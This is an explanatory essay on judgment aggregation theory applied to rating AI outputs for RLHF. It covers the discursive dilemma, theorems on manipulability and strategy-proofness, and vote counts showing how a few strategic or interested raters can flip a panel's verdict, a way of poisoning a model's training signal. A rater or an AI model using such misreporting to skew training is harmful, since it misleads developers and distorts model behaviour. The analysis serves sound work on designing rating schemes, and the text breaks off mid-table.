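# Strategic Manipulation of Judgment Aggregation in AI Feedback by Raters Who Care About Outcomes

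## Ratings of reasons, overall verdicts, and how they reach an AI model

Developers train AI models on ratings of what the models write. Some rating forms ask for an overall verdict, such as whether the model should have answered a request or which of two answers is better. Others ask about the reasons for a verdict, such as whether a claim is accurate or a request is legitimate, and a fixed rule then turns the answers into the verdict. A rater who wants a particular verdict can give a false answer about a reason to get it. Anyone who designs a rating form therefore needs to know whether this makes ratings of reasons easier to manipulate than plain verdicts. The theory relevant to this question predates language models.

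Judgment aggregation is the problem of finding collective answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, where the answers to some constrain the answers to others (Slavkovik, 2016, *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*). It belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual views into collective decisions. Most of social choice theory deals with preferences, but a judgment, unlike a preference, can be wrong. *Introduction to Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2012) borrows this distinction from legal scholarship. Two people can disagree strongly in their preferences without either being mistaken, but two people who disagree in their judgments each accept that at least one of them is wrong. For example, someone asked "Which answer do you like better?" gives a preference, while someone asked "Is this claim accurate?" gives a judgment.

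### Three raters and one request

Suppose a user asks a model which household cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed. The developer's policy has two premises, meaning propositions offered as reasons, and one verdict:

- Premise *a*: the request has a legitimate purpose.
- Premise *b*: the answer would not give serious help to someone causing harm.
- Verdict *c*: the model should answer.

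The connection rule makes the verdict *c* true exactly when the premises *a* and *b* are both true; in symbols, c ↔ (a ∧ b).

Rater 1 thinks this is a safety question and that the answer is on the back of every bottle, and so accepts both premises. Rater 2 also thinks it is a safety question, but believes a full list would really help a poisoner. Rater 3 distrusts the user's phrasing, but thinks the information is available on the bottles anyway.

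| | *a*: legitimate purpose? | *b*: no serious help to someone causing harm? | *c*: should the model answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater has applied the connection rule correctly, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the verdict that follows from them. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, described this problem in appeal courts under the name "doctrinal paradox". Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, renamed it the "discursive dilemma" because any group that decides on the basis of reasons can run into it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting to a class of similar procedures.

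The contradiction arises because the two majorities consist of different people. Raters 1 and 2 accept premise *a*, Raters 1 and 3 accept premise *b*, and only Rater 1 accepts both. Pettit points out that the same thing can happen with other numbers of people and premises. List and Pettit give a case with three premises and three voters, each of whom rejects a different premise. Every premise then wins by two votes to one, but no voter accepts the conclusion. If a rating form had a third premise, such as that the answer would be accurate, three raters with different doubts could in this way collectively approve an answer that each of them would have rejected.

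### Counting votes on reasons or on the verdict

Groups have two standard ways to avoid this inconsistency. Under premise-based voting, raters vote on each premise, and the connection rule derives the verdict from the majority answers. In the table, *a* and *b* both pass, so the model should answer. Under verdict-based voting (called conclusion-based in the literature), raters apply the connection rule privately and vote only on the verdict. In the table, *c* fails by two votes to one, so the model should refuse, and the group has no collective judgment on *a* or *b*.

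The two rules agree most of the time. Three raters can answer two yes-or-no questions in 64 ways, and only six of these produce the split in the table. When the rules disagree on a policy of the form "answer only if every condition holds", premise-based voting is always the more permissive. Any majority that accepts *c* also accepts both *a* and *b*, so every request that passes under verdict-based voting also passes under premise-based voting.

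One argument for premise-based voting is that it lets the group state its reasons. Pettit takes this argument from republican political theory, in which people are free only if nobody can interfere arbitrarily in their lives. To keep a powerful body from acting arbitrarily, people must be able to ask for its reasons and dispute them, which they can do only if its decisions follow from the reasons it gives. Under verdict-based voting, the decision may not follow from the group's reasons. The panel in the table would refuse the user, but if the user asked why, the panel would have to say that it considered the purpose legitimate and the answer harmless. Pettit adds that the result of a verdict vote depends on how much support each reason has and how far the supporting majorities overlap, and that the overlap is not itself a reason for either verdict.

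The argument fits AI rating schemes rather well. Pettit concedes that large electorates seldom agree on which considerations should settle an issue, but he counts any group that an outside authority has told to decide on specified grounds among the clear cases where the argument applies. A panel of raters working from a developer's policy is such a group. Dietrich and List's *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007) associates verdict-based voting with an opposing ideal, the liberal idea that a group should settle only what to do and leave each member's reasons private.

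Premise-based voting can also give results that look plainly wrong. Pettit discusses a court that must order a retrial if the trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge of three accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. A vote on the grounds denies the retrial, although two of the three judges think the appellant should have one. The cleaning-products table shows the same problem if it is read as a list of grounds for refusal, since each ground gets one vote in three but two raters would refuse. Pettit replies that the group can treat the odd result as a sign that one of the votes on the grounds needs revising, or can require a unanimous vote to dismiss a ground. A developer who fears a harmful answer more than a needless refusal might well choose unanimity. Kornhauser and Sager held that neither method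 is always better for courts. They proposed that judges hold a "metavote" on which to use, after discussing questions such as whether the outcome or the rationale matters more in the case.

The other standard argument concerns accuracy and rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. The theorem assumes an odd number *n* of raters, at least three, who make independent mistakes and have the same chance *p* of judging a proposition correctly, where *p* is above one half but below 1. The majority is then right more often than a single rater, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the panel grows. *Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) applies the theorem to the choice between the two rules. Premise-based voting is always better at reaching the right verdict for the right reasons, and usually better at reaching the right verdict regardless of the reasons.

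The mathematics is short. Write M(p) for the chance that a majority of the panel is right when each rater is right with chance *p*:

M(p) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than n/2.

Under premise-based voting, the panel gets both premises right with chance M(p) × M(p). Under verdict-based voting, a single rater gets both premises right with chance p², so the chance that a majority of raters do so is M(p²). Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, a shorter version of the same work, also give formulas for reaching the right verdict by any route, lucky mistakes included. These need one more number, the chance *q* that a given premise is true. For raters who are right 70% of the time about each premise, and premises that are true half the time, the formulas give:

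| | Premise-based voting | Verdict-based voting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 raters, right verdict for the right reasons | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| 3 raters, right verdict by any route | 80.7% | 80.9% |
| 11 raters, right verdict for the right reasons | 85.0% | 47.3% |
| 11 raters, right verdict by any route | 92.5% | 86.1% |

With eleven raters, premise-based voting clearly does better, because a rater who is right 70% of the time on each premise is right on both only 49% of the time. When a request does deserve an answer, such a rater is slightly more likely than not to vote against answering, and adding more raters of the same quality makes the panel more likely to err. With three raters, the advantage disappears if only the verdict has to be right. Verdict-based voting benefits from mistakes that happen to produce a correct refusal, and Bovens and Rabinowicz find that it does best when the panel is small,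 the raters are weak and the premises are seldom true. A scheme that assigns three hurried raters to each suspicious request comes close to these conditions, so the accuracy argument for premise-based voting is weaker for AI feedback than the theorem alone suggests.

It also requires independent errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that errors in panels of language-model judges are so correlated that nine judges are worth about two independent votes. Finally, it requires honest answers, which premise-based voting does not always reward.

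### From ratings to a trained model

A court's vote settles one case. A rater's vote goes into training, where it affects how a model treats requests that no rater has seen. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into four steps:

1. Raters compare or rank several outputs of the model by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
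2. If several raters judged the same output, the developer combines their answers, for instance by majority vote.
3. The developer trains a reward model on the combined labels. This is a separate model that gives a score to any output, rated or not.
4. The developer adjusts the AI model by reinforcement learning, so that it more often produces outputs that score well.

Raters usually label responses by comparison: a rater sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. The label records this overall verdict but not the rater's reasons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how such labels are turned into scores. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a rater prefers response *y* to response *y′* with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where *r* is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). If two responses have equal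 scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. Training fits the scores that make the recorded labels most probable.

Two details of this process matter to anyone who wants to tamper with it. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems reduce disagreement to a single label by majority vote before fitting the scores, so a two-to-one split is treated the same as a unanimous vote. They also show that a slight lead in score can shift a large share of the trained model's responses if the developer sets a low penalty for moving away from the model's starting point.

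Some developers replace the reward model with a grader, a language model that judges each output during training, often against a rubric (a list of criteria it checks one at a time). A rubric makes the premises explicit, since each criterion is a separate judgment, though rubrics differ in how they combine the answers. People and other models still influence the grader. For *ARISE-RL* (2026), six experts, three in travel planning and three in research and academic writing, wrote the criteria, each of which had to be a single assertion that a grader could verify independently. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), researchers chose a grader from five candidate models by measuring how closely each one's judgments matched the majority judgment of three leading models on 40 sampled responses. So a majority vote can be part of the process even when no human rates anything.

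The process also repeats. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production systems in which developers keep updating the preference data, the safety policies and the reward models. A rater who learns how past ratings changed the model can use that knowledge in later ratings.

### Who the raters are and what they want

Paid annotators do much of the rating. Developers also hire experts for questions that need expertise, and red-teamers who try to provoke a model into misbehaving and report what happens. Ordinary users rate answers when they press a thumbs-up button or vote on a public leaderboard. Where anyone can rate, some raters may belong to an organized campaign.

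Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or, as a representative sample of the public, they may have some authority to decide how the model should behave. What counts as misreporting depends on the role. Raters who extend the designers' judgment misreport if they give their personal opinions, while those who supply evidence misreport if they give answers they believe are false. But if a developer asks a representative panel what the system should be allowed to produce, panel members do nothing wrong by voting for what they want. The jury theorem and most of the worry about manipulation concern evidence about facts.

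Even a rater with firm and accurate beliefs may not want the group to share them. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions lead to global warming. Taxes on emissions will go up if and only if a group he belongs to accepts that proposition. He profits from low taxes, so he wants the group to reject it even though he believes it. Whether a given person wants the group to accept what they believe is an empirical matter.

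Dietrich and List define two kinds of voter whose wishes do follow from their beliefs. An outcome-oriented rater wants the group's verdict to match their own sincere verdict, and does not care what the group concludes about the premises. If Rater 3 is outcome-oriented, they want the model to refuse the question about cleaning products, on whatever grounds. A reason-oriented rater wants the group's judgments on the premises to match their own, and does not care about the verdict. If Rater 3 is reason-oriented, they want the panel to find the purpose illegitimate and the information harmless, perhaps because later panels will treat those findings as precedents. According to Dietrich and List, economists tend to assume that people care about outcomes, while many advocates of deliberative democracy expect people to care about reasons when they deliberate.

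The oil-company owner is an interested rater, one who wants a particular verdict whatever he believes to be true, so he fits neither description. In AI feedback, this might be a marketer who wants the model to recommend a product, or a rival's employee who wants it to refuse as much as possible. Evidence that changes an outcome-oriented rater's mind about a request also changes the verdict he or she wants, but it doesn't change the verdict an interested rater wants. The owner would vote against his belief even if the group voted on a single question with no separate premises, so a developer can't get an honest vote from him merely by asking only for the verdict.

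## Proofs about a single rater who misreports

When the three raters judge the cleaning-products request honestly, premise-based voting makes the model answer it. Rater 3 thinks the model should refuse, and can bring about a refusal alone. Raters 1 and 2 both accept premise *a*, so the panel finds the purpose legitimate however Rater 3 votes. On premise *b*, Rater 1 votes yes and Rater 2 votes no, so Rater 3's vote decides it. If Rater 3 honestly votes yes, *b* passes and the model answers, but if they vote no, *b* fails and the model refuses.

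Dietrich and List give an example with the same pattern of votes, in which a university committee decides on tenure, and credit Ferejohn with noticing the problem informally. Rater 2 could do the same thing by voting against *a*, if Rater 3 is honest. Rater 1 wants the model to answer and has no reason to lie. In general, a rater who wants a refusal never does worse by voting no on both premises, because an extra no can only make a premise fail, which can only turn an answer into a refusal.

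The lie is hard to detect because Rater 3 rejects *a*, *b* and *c*, which is consistent, so a form that checks each ballot against the connection rule would accept it. The lie also does damage beyond this one request. The panel has now found that the answer would seriously help someone causing harm, although two of its three members believe the opposite. A developer who trains on the panel's findings about premises as well as its verdicts would be training on a false finding.

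Under verdict-based voting, Rater 3 gains nothing by lying. Raters 2 and 3 both vote no on *c*, so the model refuses. Rater 1 loses this vote but can't gain by misreporting either, because the only other option is to vote against the verdict they want.

### Opportunity and incentive

Rater 3 can change the verdict whether or not they care about it. Dietrich and List therefore separate the opportunity to manipulate, which depends only on the voting rule, from the incentive to do so, which also depends on what the rater wants.

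In their definition of opportunity, a rule is manipulable on a proposition *p* if, for some combination of honest judgments, a rater disagrees with the group about *p* but could change the group's answer to match their honest one by submitting a different ballot while everyone else's stays the same. The false answer need not be about *p*. Rater 3, for example, misreports *b* to change *c*. A rule is non-manipulable on a set of propositions if no such case exists for any of them. A single case is enough to make a rule manipulable, so a manipulable rule may still be safe most of the time. Under premise-based voting with three raters and two premises, such cases arise in only six of the 64 combinations of answers, the ones where the two rules disagree.

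Theorem 1 identifies all the rules that leave no opportunity. If raters may hold any consistent and complete set of judgments, a rule is non-manipulable exactly when it meets two conditions:

- **Independence:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the raters' judgments on that proposition.
- **Monotonicity:** if the group accepts a proposition and one more rater comes to accept it, the group still accepts it.

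To see why these conditions are enough, suppose a rater disagrees with the group about *p* and submits a false ballot. If the ballot keeps their honest answer on *p*, nobody's answer on *p* has changed, so by independence the group's judgment on *p* stays the same. If the ballot reverses their answer on *p*, the rater has joined the side that was already winning, and by monotonicity that side still wins.

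The conditions are also necessary. If monotonicity failed, a group that accepts *p* could reject it when one more rater supported it. A rater who sincerely rejects *p* could then defeat it by pretending to accept it. If independence failed, the group's judgment on *p* could differ between two sets of ballots even though each rater gives the same answer on *p* in both. If we replace the ballots in one set with those in the other, one rater at a time, the group's judgment on *p* must flip at some rater's turn. That rater's answer on *p* is the same in both ballots, so the group agrees with it under one ballot and disagrees under the other. If the honest ballot leads to disagreement, the rater gains by submitting the other.

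Verdict-based voting meets both conditions, since it counts only the answers on *c*, and an extra vote for *c* never defeats it. Premise-based voting meets them on *a* and *b*, because each premise has its own majority vote, but it violates independence on *c*. The verdicts on the three ballots are yes, no and no both when everyone is honest and after Rater 3's false vote on *b*, but the model answers in the first case and refuses in the second.

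Critics of independence object that it ignores the logical links between propositions. In *Judgment aggregation*, List and Puppe (2007) defend it on the grounds that, together with monotonicity, it rules out manipulation. A developer can also use independence to test a rating scheme. If two sets of ballots contain the same individual verdicts on a proposition but the scheme produces different group verdicts on it, some rater could have an opportunity to misreport.

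### When only a dictatorship is left

Verdict-based voting passes this test, but it leaves *a* and *b* undecided. A developer might want a rule that can't be manipulated and also gives a consistent answer on every proposition. Theorem 2 concerns rules that meet four conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of consistent and complete individual judgments.
- **Collective rationality:** the group's judgments are always consistent, and they include a yes or a no on every proposition.
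- **Responsiveness:** for every proposition that could be true or false, some ballots lead the group to accept it and others do not.
- **Non-manipulability:** no rater ever has an opportunity to manipulate any proposition.

If the propositions have enough logical links between them, the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts the judgments of one particular rater.

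Dietrich and List call the required pattern of links path-connectedness. The agenda is the set of propositions that the group must judge, together with their negations. One proposition conditionally entails another if the first, combined with some further propositions on the agenda, implies the second. The further propositions must be compatible with the first proposition and, separately, with the negation of the second. An agenda is path-connected if a chain of conditional entailments leads from any proposition on it to any other, including its own negation.

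The agenda with two premises and the rule "*c* exactly when *a* and *b*" is path-connected. Write *r* for the connection rule itself, which Dietrich and List put to the vote along with everything else. These are the steps that start from *a*, *c* and their negations:

| From | To | Assuming |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *c* | *r* and *b* |
| *a* | not *c* | not *r*, and *b* |
| not *a* | *c* | not *r*, and *b* |
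| not *a* | not *c* | *r* and *b* |
| *c* | *r* | *a* and *b* |
| *c* | not *r* | not *a* |
| not *c* | *r* | not *a* |
| not *c* | not *r* | *a* and *b* |

For example, if *a* and *b* are true, then *c* must be true when the connection rule holds and false when it does not. Every step also works backwards with the negations switched, so because *a* can force "not *c*", *c* can force "not *a*". Premise *b* behaves like *a*. A chain from *a* to its own negation therefore runs from *a* to *c* and then from *c* to "not *a*".

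The proof uses these chains to concentrate power in fewer and fewer hands:

1. By Theorem 1, the rule is independent and monotonic. For each proposition there are therefore winning coalitions, meaning sets of raters whose support is enough for the group to accept it. The full panel is always one of them.
2. The same coalitions win on every proposition. Suppose a coalition wins on *a*. Let its members accept *a*, *b*, *c* and *r*, and let everyone else accept *b* and *r* but reject *a* and *c*. The group accepts *a*, *b* and *r*, so to be consistent it must accept *c*. Only the coalition supports *c*, so the coalition wins on *c* too. The same argument works for each step in a chain.
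3. If two coalitions win, so does their overlap. In the cleaning-products table, Raters 1 and 2 accept *a*, and Raters 1 and 3 accept *b*. If both pairs are winning coalitions, the group must accept *c*, which only Rater 1 supports. Rater 1 is then a winning coalition alone.
4. It follows that the raters who belong to every winning coalition form a winning coalition themselves. Choose one of them. The rest of the panel can't win without this rater. If everyone else accepts a proposition and this rater rejects it, the group must therefore side with this rater, who is a dictator.

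Theorem 2 resembles a theorem about elections that Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. They showed that only a dictatorship is strategy-proof if at least three options can win, voters may rank them in any order, and the rule always picks a single winner. Theorem 2 concerns judgments on a whole set of propositions rather than the choice of one option.

Much of the underlying mathematics comes from Nehring and Puppe, who were studying voting in general. *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Part I* shows that strategy-proof rules for a broad class of preferences amount to a separate vote on each issue. *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Part II* (2005) gives the exact condition, called total blockedness, under which only dictatorships remain. Path-connectedness is a variant of this condition. Dietrich and List acknowledge that for many logics, including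 the ordinary one used here, Theorem 2 follows from Nehring and Puppe's work together with Theorem 1.

Theorem 2 assumes that the agenda is path-connected, which fits AI feedback badly. Half the steps in the table above either assume or conclude that the connection rule is false. In a rating scheme, the developer usually sets the connection rule, so raters cannot reject it. Without those steps, chains can still lead from accepting one proposition to rejecting another, but never from a rejection to an acceptance, so the agenda is no longer path-connected.

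*Consistent Judgement Aggregation* (Nehring and Puppe, 2007) shows that if the policy is "answer only if every premise holds", some rules other than dictatorship are possible, but all of them are oligarchies. The group accepts a proposition if every member of a fixed set of raters accepts it, and otherwise rejects it. If the developer wants to treat all raters equally, that set must be the whole panel, so the rule is unanimity with "no" as the default. This rule is always consistent, because everyone accepts *c* exactly when everyone accepts both *a* and *b*. But it gives each rater a veto, so one overcautious rater could make the model refuse every request the panel sees.

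Even this option is unavailable when the policy is slightly more complicated. Nehring and Puppe show that only dictatorships remain for a rule of the form "*a*, and either *b* or *d*". A developer might easily write such a rule, for instance that the model should answer if the purpose is legitimate and the information is either harmless or already public. So fixing the connection rule in advance helps only with the simplest policies, and even then every rater must have a veto.

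### What the rater has to want

An opportunity to manipulate matters only if a rater wants to use it. Dietrich and List connect opportunity with incentive by introducing closeness-respecting preferences. Suppose one set of group judgments agrees with a rater's own judgments everywhere a second set does. A rater with closeness-respecting preferences then likes the first set at least as much as the second. If each set agrees with the rater on a judgment where the other doesn't, the definition doesn't determine which one the rater prefers.

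Such preferences are plausible for raters who want the group to reach the truth as they see it. Dietrich and List add that people who want the same results and disagree only about the facts can also have them. An in-house safety team might be such a group.

By Theorem 4, a rule is strategy-proof for raters with closeness-respecting preferences exactly when it is non-manipulable. If a rule is non-manipulable, the honest result agrees with the rater on every proposition where the result of a lie would, so the honest result is at least as close to the rater's views. If a rule is manipulable on some proposition, a rater who cares only about that proposition has closeness-respecting preferences and gains by lying.

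The theorem also holds when raters care about closeness on only some of the propositions, so it covers both outcome-oriented and reason-oriented raters. Premise-based voting is non-manipulable on the premises, so it is strategy-proof for reason-oriented raters (Dietrich and List's Proposition 1). If Rater 3 is reason-oriented, voting falsely on *b* only makes the result worse for them, because it turns a finding they agree with into one they think is wrong. Premise-based voting is not strategy-proof for outcome-oriented raters, but if they all vote to their best advantage, it leads to the same verdict as verdict-based voting.

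| What the rater cares about | Premise-based voting | Verdict-based voting |
|---|---|---|
| Only the premises (reason-oriented) | Strategy-proof | Strategy-proof |
| Only the verdict (outcome-oriented) | Not strategy-proof | Strategy-proof |
| Agreement on premises and verdict, in any mixture | Not strategy-proof | Strategy-proof |
| A particular verdict, whatever they believe (interested) | Not strategy-proof | Not strategy-proof |

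Real raters probably care about both reasons and verdicts. If Rater 3 lies about *b*, they lose agreement on *b* and gain agreement on *c*, and we can't predict from the theory which matters more to them. Proposition 1 therefore gives a developer much less assurance than it may seem to. It rules out manipulation of premise-based voting only if raters don't care what the model ends up doing, and people who volunteer to rate a model's handling of dangerous or political requests often will care.

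### Rating schemes that avoid the impossibility

A developer could give up any of the conditions in Theorem 2. Dietrich and List consider three ways of doing so that they find defensible, and each corresponds to a way of collecting feedback.

**Collecting only verdicts** gives up completeness, and with it the stated reasons and the accuracy that favor premise-based voting in larger panels. If the developer also asks for reasons and puts each to a separate majority vote, the scheme is still non-manipulable, because the votes on one question don't affect the result on another, but the original inconsistency returns. If the developer then lets the findings on *a* and *b* overrule the vote on *c*, Rater 3 again has a reason to lie.

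The protection also requires a single yes-or-no verdict. Dietrich and List point out that rankings of three or more options form a path-connected agenda too, because a consistent ranking that puts *x* above *y* and *y* above *z* must put *x* above *z*. If raters compare three responses in pairs and the developer needs one consistent ranking of them, Theorem 2 applies even though the raters give no reasons for their judgments.

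**Requiring a supermajority.** Here the group accepts a proposition only if at least *m* of the *n* raters accept it, and accepts its negation only if at least *m* reject it. Every such rule is independent and monotonic, and so non-manipulable. Whether it is also consistent depends on how high *m* is. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, prove that it is consistent exactly when

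m > n − n/z,

where *z* is the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda. A set of propositions is minimally inconsistent if its members can't all be true together, but removing any one of them makes the rest compatible.

In the cleaning-products case, with the connection rule fixed, the largest such set is *a*, *b* and "not *c*", so *z* is 3 and the threshold must be more than two thirds. *When to defer to supermajority testimony* (List, 2006) gives a short proof that works for sets of any size. If more than two thirds of the raters accept each of the three propositions, fewer than one third dissent from each. Together the dissenters make up less than the whole panel, so at least one rater accepts all three. But no rater with consistent judgments can do that, so the three supermajorities can't occur together.

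For a panel of nine, the formula requires seven votes. Suppose five raters accept both premises, two accept only *a*, and two accept only *b*:

| Proposition | Votes for | Votes against | Result with a threshold of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 7 | 2 | Accepted |
| *b* | 7 | 2 | Accepted |
| *c* | 5 | 4 | Undecided |

The panel accepts both reasons for answering but reaches no verdict. Dietrich and List prove that when *z* is 3 or more, only unanimity ensures that a group accepts whatever follows from the propositions it accepts. The developer could get a verdict by deriving *c* from *a* and *b*, but this would make the scheme manipulable again. One of the two raters who accept only *a* could withdraw that vote, leaving *a* with six votes and blocking the answer. The developer could instead drop undecided requests from the training data, but these are the contested cases on which it most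 needs guidance.

Supermajorities also become impractical as policies gain premises. If a policy has *k* premises that must all hold, *z* is *k* + 1. With ten premises, a panel of nine would have to be unanimous. A panel of three needs unanimity even with two premises, and it would decide nothing in the original table.

A developer can ensure that the group's judgments are always consistent by asking the questions in a fixed order and letting earlier answers settle later ones, as in a decision tree. But Dietrich and List's paper on quota rules shows that, under mild conditions, such a procedure is strategy-proof only if the order of the questions never affects the result. With the same threshold for every question and a *z* of 3 or more, order independence again requires unanimity.

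The remaining option is to give up universal domain by ruling out certain combinations of judgments, which discussion could do if it lines raters up on one dimension. List (2003), in *A possibility theorem on aggregation over multiple interconnected propositions*, proved that majority voting on every proposition is consistent if the raters' judgments are what he calls unidimensionally aligned. This means that the raters can be arranged from left to right so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it stands on one side of everyone who rejects it.

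The three raters in the original table can't stand in such a line. The votes on *a* and *b* put Rater 1 in the middle, but Rater 1 is the only one who accepts *c*. Suppose, however, that a discussion persuades Rater 3 that a full list of dangerous mixtures really would help a poisoner:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | No | No |
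| Majority | Yes | No | No |

The raters are now ordered from most permissive to most cautious. They still disagree about every proposition, but the majority judgments are consistent and match those of Rater 2, the middle rater. This always happens with an odd number of aligned raters, because a majority that starts at one end of the order must include the middle rater.

This scheme keeps a collective judgment on every premise and gives nobody a veto, so in theory it gives up the least. The difficulty is getting the raters to line up. Discussion might produce this alignment, but Dietrich and List report that as a hypothesis from the literature on deliberative democracy, and a developer can't count on it. Many paid raters never talk to each other. Discussion also makes raters' errors less likely to be independent, and the accuracy argument for premise-based voting requires independence. A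 rater who submits a ballot that doesn't fit the line can also make the majority judgments inconsistent, and the developer then needs a second rule to resolve the inconsistency.

A developer could also loosen the connection rule. *Justifiable Group Choice* (Nehring and Puppe, 2009) studies policies that settle some cases and leave others to the judges' discretion. Such a policy could require the model to refuse if the purpose is illegitimate and to answer if both premises hold, but let raters decide either way if the purpose is legitimate and the answer might help someone cause harm. Majority votes on *a* and *c* and a unanimity requirement for *b* then always give consistent results. The scheme is non-manipulable because each proposition has its own vote, and the group reaches a finding on every proposition. In the original table, the panel would find the purpose legitimate, fail to agree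 that the answer is harmless, and refuse by two votes to one.

This design suits AI feedback better than requiring unanimity for everything, because no single rater can block an answer. But any rater can still veto a finding of harmlessness. The written policy also no longer determines the verdict in the discretionary cases, so the findings on the premises can't fully explain it.

### Raters who want a verdict they do not believe

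None of these schemes protects against interested raters. Non-manipulability only means that raters can't bring the group's judgment into line with their own by lying. But an interested rater, like the oil-company owner, may want the group to reach a judgment that the rater thinks is false.

Theorem 4 doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that raters prefer group judgments closer to their own. Dietrich and List note that without some such link between beliefs and wishes, strategy-proofness is harder to achieve than non-manipulability. Even a dictatorship isn't strategy-proof then, because if the owner were the dictator, he would report that emissions do not cause global warming, and the group would adopt his false report.

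No useful rule is strategy-proof if raters might want any result. Suppose that in some situation a rater's honest ballot leads to one result and a different ballot would lead to another. A rater with the same beliefs who prefers the second result gains by lying. A rule can prevent this only if no rater's ballot ever changes the result, and then there is no point in collecting ratings. Developers therefore need safeguards beyond the voting rule against interested raters, such as choosing raters with no stake in the result, checking their answers against known cases, or making the panel large enough that one false vote seldom matters.

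## How many raters it takes to change a verdict

One false vote seldom matters in a large panel, but many raters can misreport at once, and the effect depends on what they want. If the model may answer only when every premise holds, outcome-oriented raters who misreport can only move the panel toward the verdict most of its members already hold. Interested raters can move it toward either verdict, and premise-based voting makes one direction easier and the other harder.

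### When every rater cares only about the verdict

Dietrich and List's Theorem 5 covers panels in which every rater is outcome-oriented, under policies where the verdict requires every premise or where any one premise is enough. Premise-based and verdict-based voting then lead to the same verdict if each rater submits a weakly dominant ballot. Such a ballot gives the rater at least as good a result as any other ballot would, however the others vote.

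For the policy "answer only if every premise holds", the proof takes three steps:

1. A rater who thinks the model should refuse votes no on every premise, including any they accept. As with Rater 3, this never leads to a worse result for them.
2. A rater who thinks the model should answer votes yes on every premise. This ballot is honest, because nobody can consistently accept the verdict without accepting all the premises.
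3. Every premise therefore gets the same number of yes votes, which is the number of raters who accept the verdict. If they are a majority, every premise passes, and otherwise every premise fails.

Under verdict-based voting, an honest vote is weakly dominant, so the same majority decides. Dietrich and List call this result surprising because researchers in the field treat the two rules as opposites.

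In the cleaning-products panel, Raters 2 and 3 would vote no on both premises. The model would refuse, as it does under verdict-based voting, but the panel would reject both premises even though a majority believes each one. The votes on the premises would only repeat the vote on the verdict, so a developer who chose premise-based voting to learn the panel's reasons would learn nothing about them.

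The accuracy advantage also disappears if all the raters are outcome-oriented and vote strategically. In the earlier example with eleven raters, the chance of a correct verdict then falls from 92.5% to 86.1%, the same as under verdict-based voting.

### Panels that mix honest and strategic raters

Most panels probably contain some raters who answer honestly and some who vote for the verdict they want. Under the rule "answer only if every premise holds", the strategic raters can't defeat a majority that disagrees with them. If most raters think the model should answer, they vote yes on every premise whether they are honest or strategic, and the model answers. If most think it should refuse, the only false votes are against premises the voter accepts, and these can only turn an answer into a refusal. So the panel reaches either the verdict that honest premise-based voting would have given or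 the one most of its members hold.

Suppose that, on a panel of 101 raters, 41 accept both *a* and *b*, 30 accept only *a* and 30 accept only *b*. Each premise passes by 71 votes to 30, so the model answers, although 60 raters think it should refuse. Changing the verdict takes 21 strategic voters. If that many of the raters who accept only *a* vote against it, *a* fails by 51 votes to 50 and the model refuses. The counts for this panel and the later ones are original calculations, not published results.

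The 21 must all come from the same group. If 20 of the strategic raters accept only *a* and another 20 accept only *b*, each premise keeps 51 votes and the model still answers despite 40 false ballots. With 41 strategic raters among the 60, at least 21 must belong to one group, so a refusal is certain.

When everyone in this panel is honest, no rater can change the result alone. Honest voting is therefore an equilibrium too, and Theorem 5 doesn't show that the raters would abandon it. Dietrich and List (2026) note in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that whether people use an opportunity to manipulate depends on how much they know about the others' judgments and whether they care about being truthful. A rater with even a slight dislike of lying might well vote honestly here.

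Is the refusal a harm? On the liberal view that a group should settle only what to do, the strategic raters have corrected a mistake, since most of the panel wanted a refusal all along. On Pettit's view they have overridden the panel's reasons. If all that matters is getting the verdict right, the answer depends on the size of the panel. Under the same assumptions about accuracy as in that example, the formulas that Bovens and Rabinowicz use give the chance that answering is correct when honest premise-based voting favors an answer and most raters favor a refusal:

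| Size of panel | Chance that the model should answer |
|---|---|
| 3 raters | 49% |
| 11 raters | 76% |
| 101 raters | Over 99% |

Strategic refusals do about as much good as harm in a panel of three, but in a panel of 101 they nearly always replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. This holds only if the raters' errors are independent.

Raters may also cast all-yes and all-no ballots because they want the panel to be right. de Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, study voters who all want the correct verdict and differ only in the evidence they have seen. They prove that premise-based voting can reproduce any symmetric equilibrium of verdict-based voting, meaning one in which all voters follow the same strategy. Each voter submits premise votes that imply the verdict they would have voted for. In some cases premise-based voting also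 has strictly better equilibria, so it is at least as good for these voters if they settle on the best equilibrium. A developer who sees only all-yes and all-no ballots therefore can't conclude that the raters are acting in bad faith.

The reassuring result about majorities depends on the form of the policy. Suppose the model should answer if *a* holds and at least one of *b* and *d* holds:

| Number of raters | *a* | *b* | *d* | Should the model answer? |
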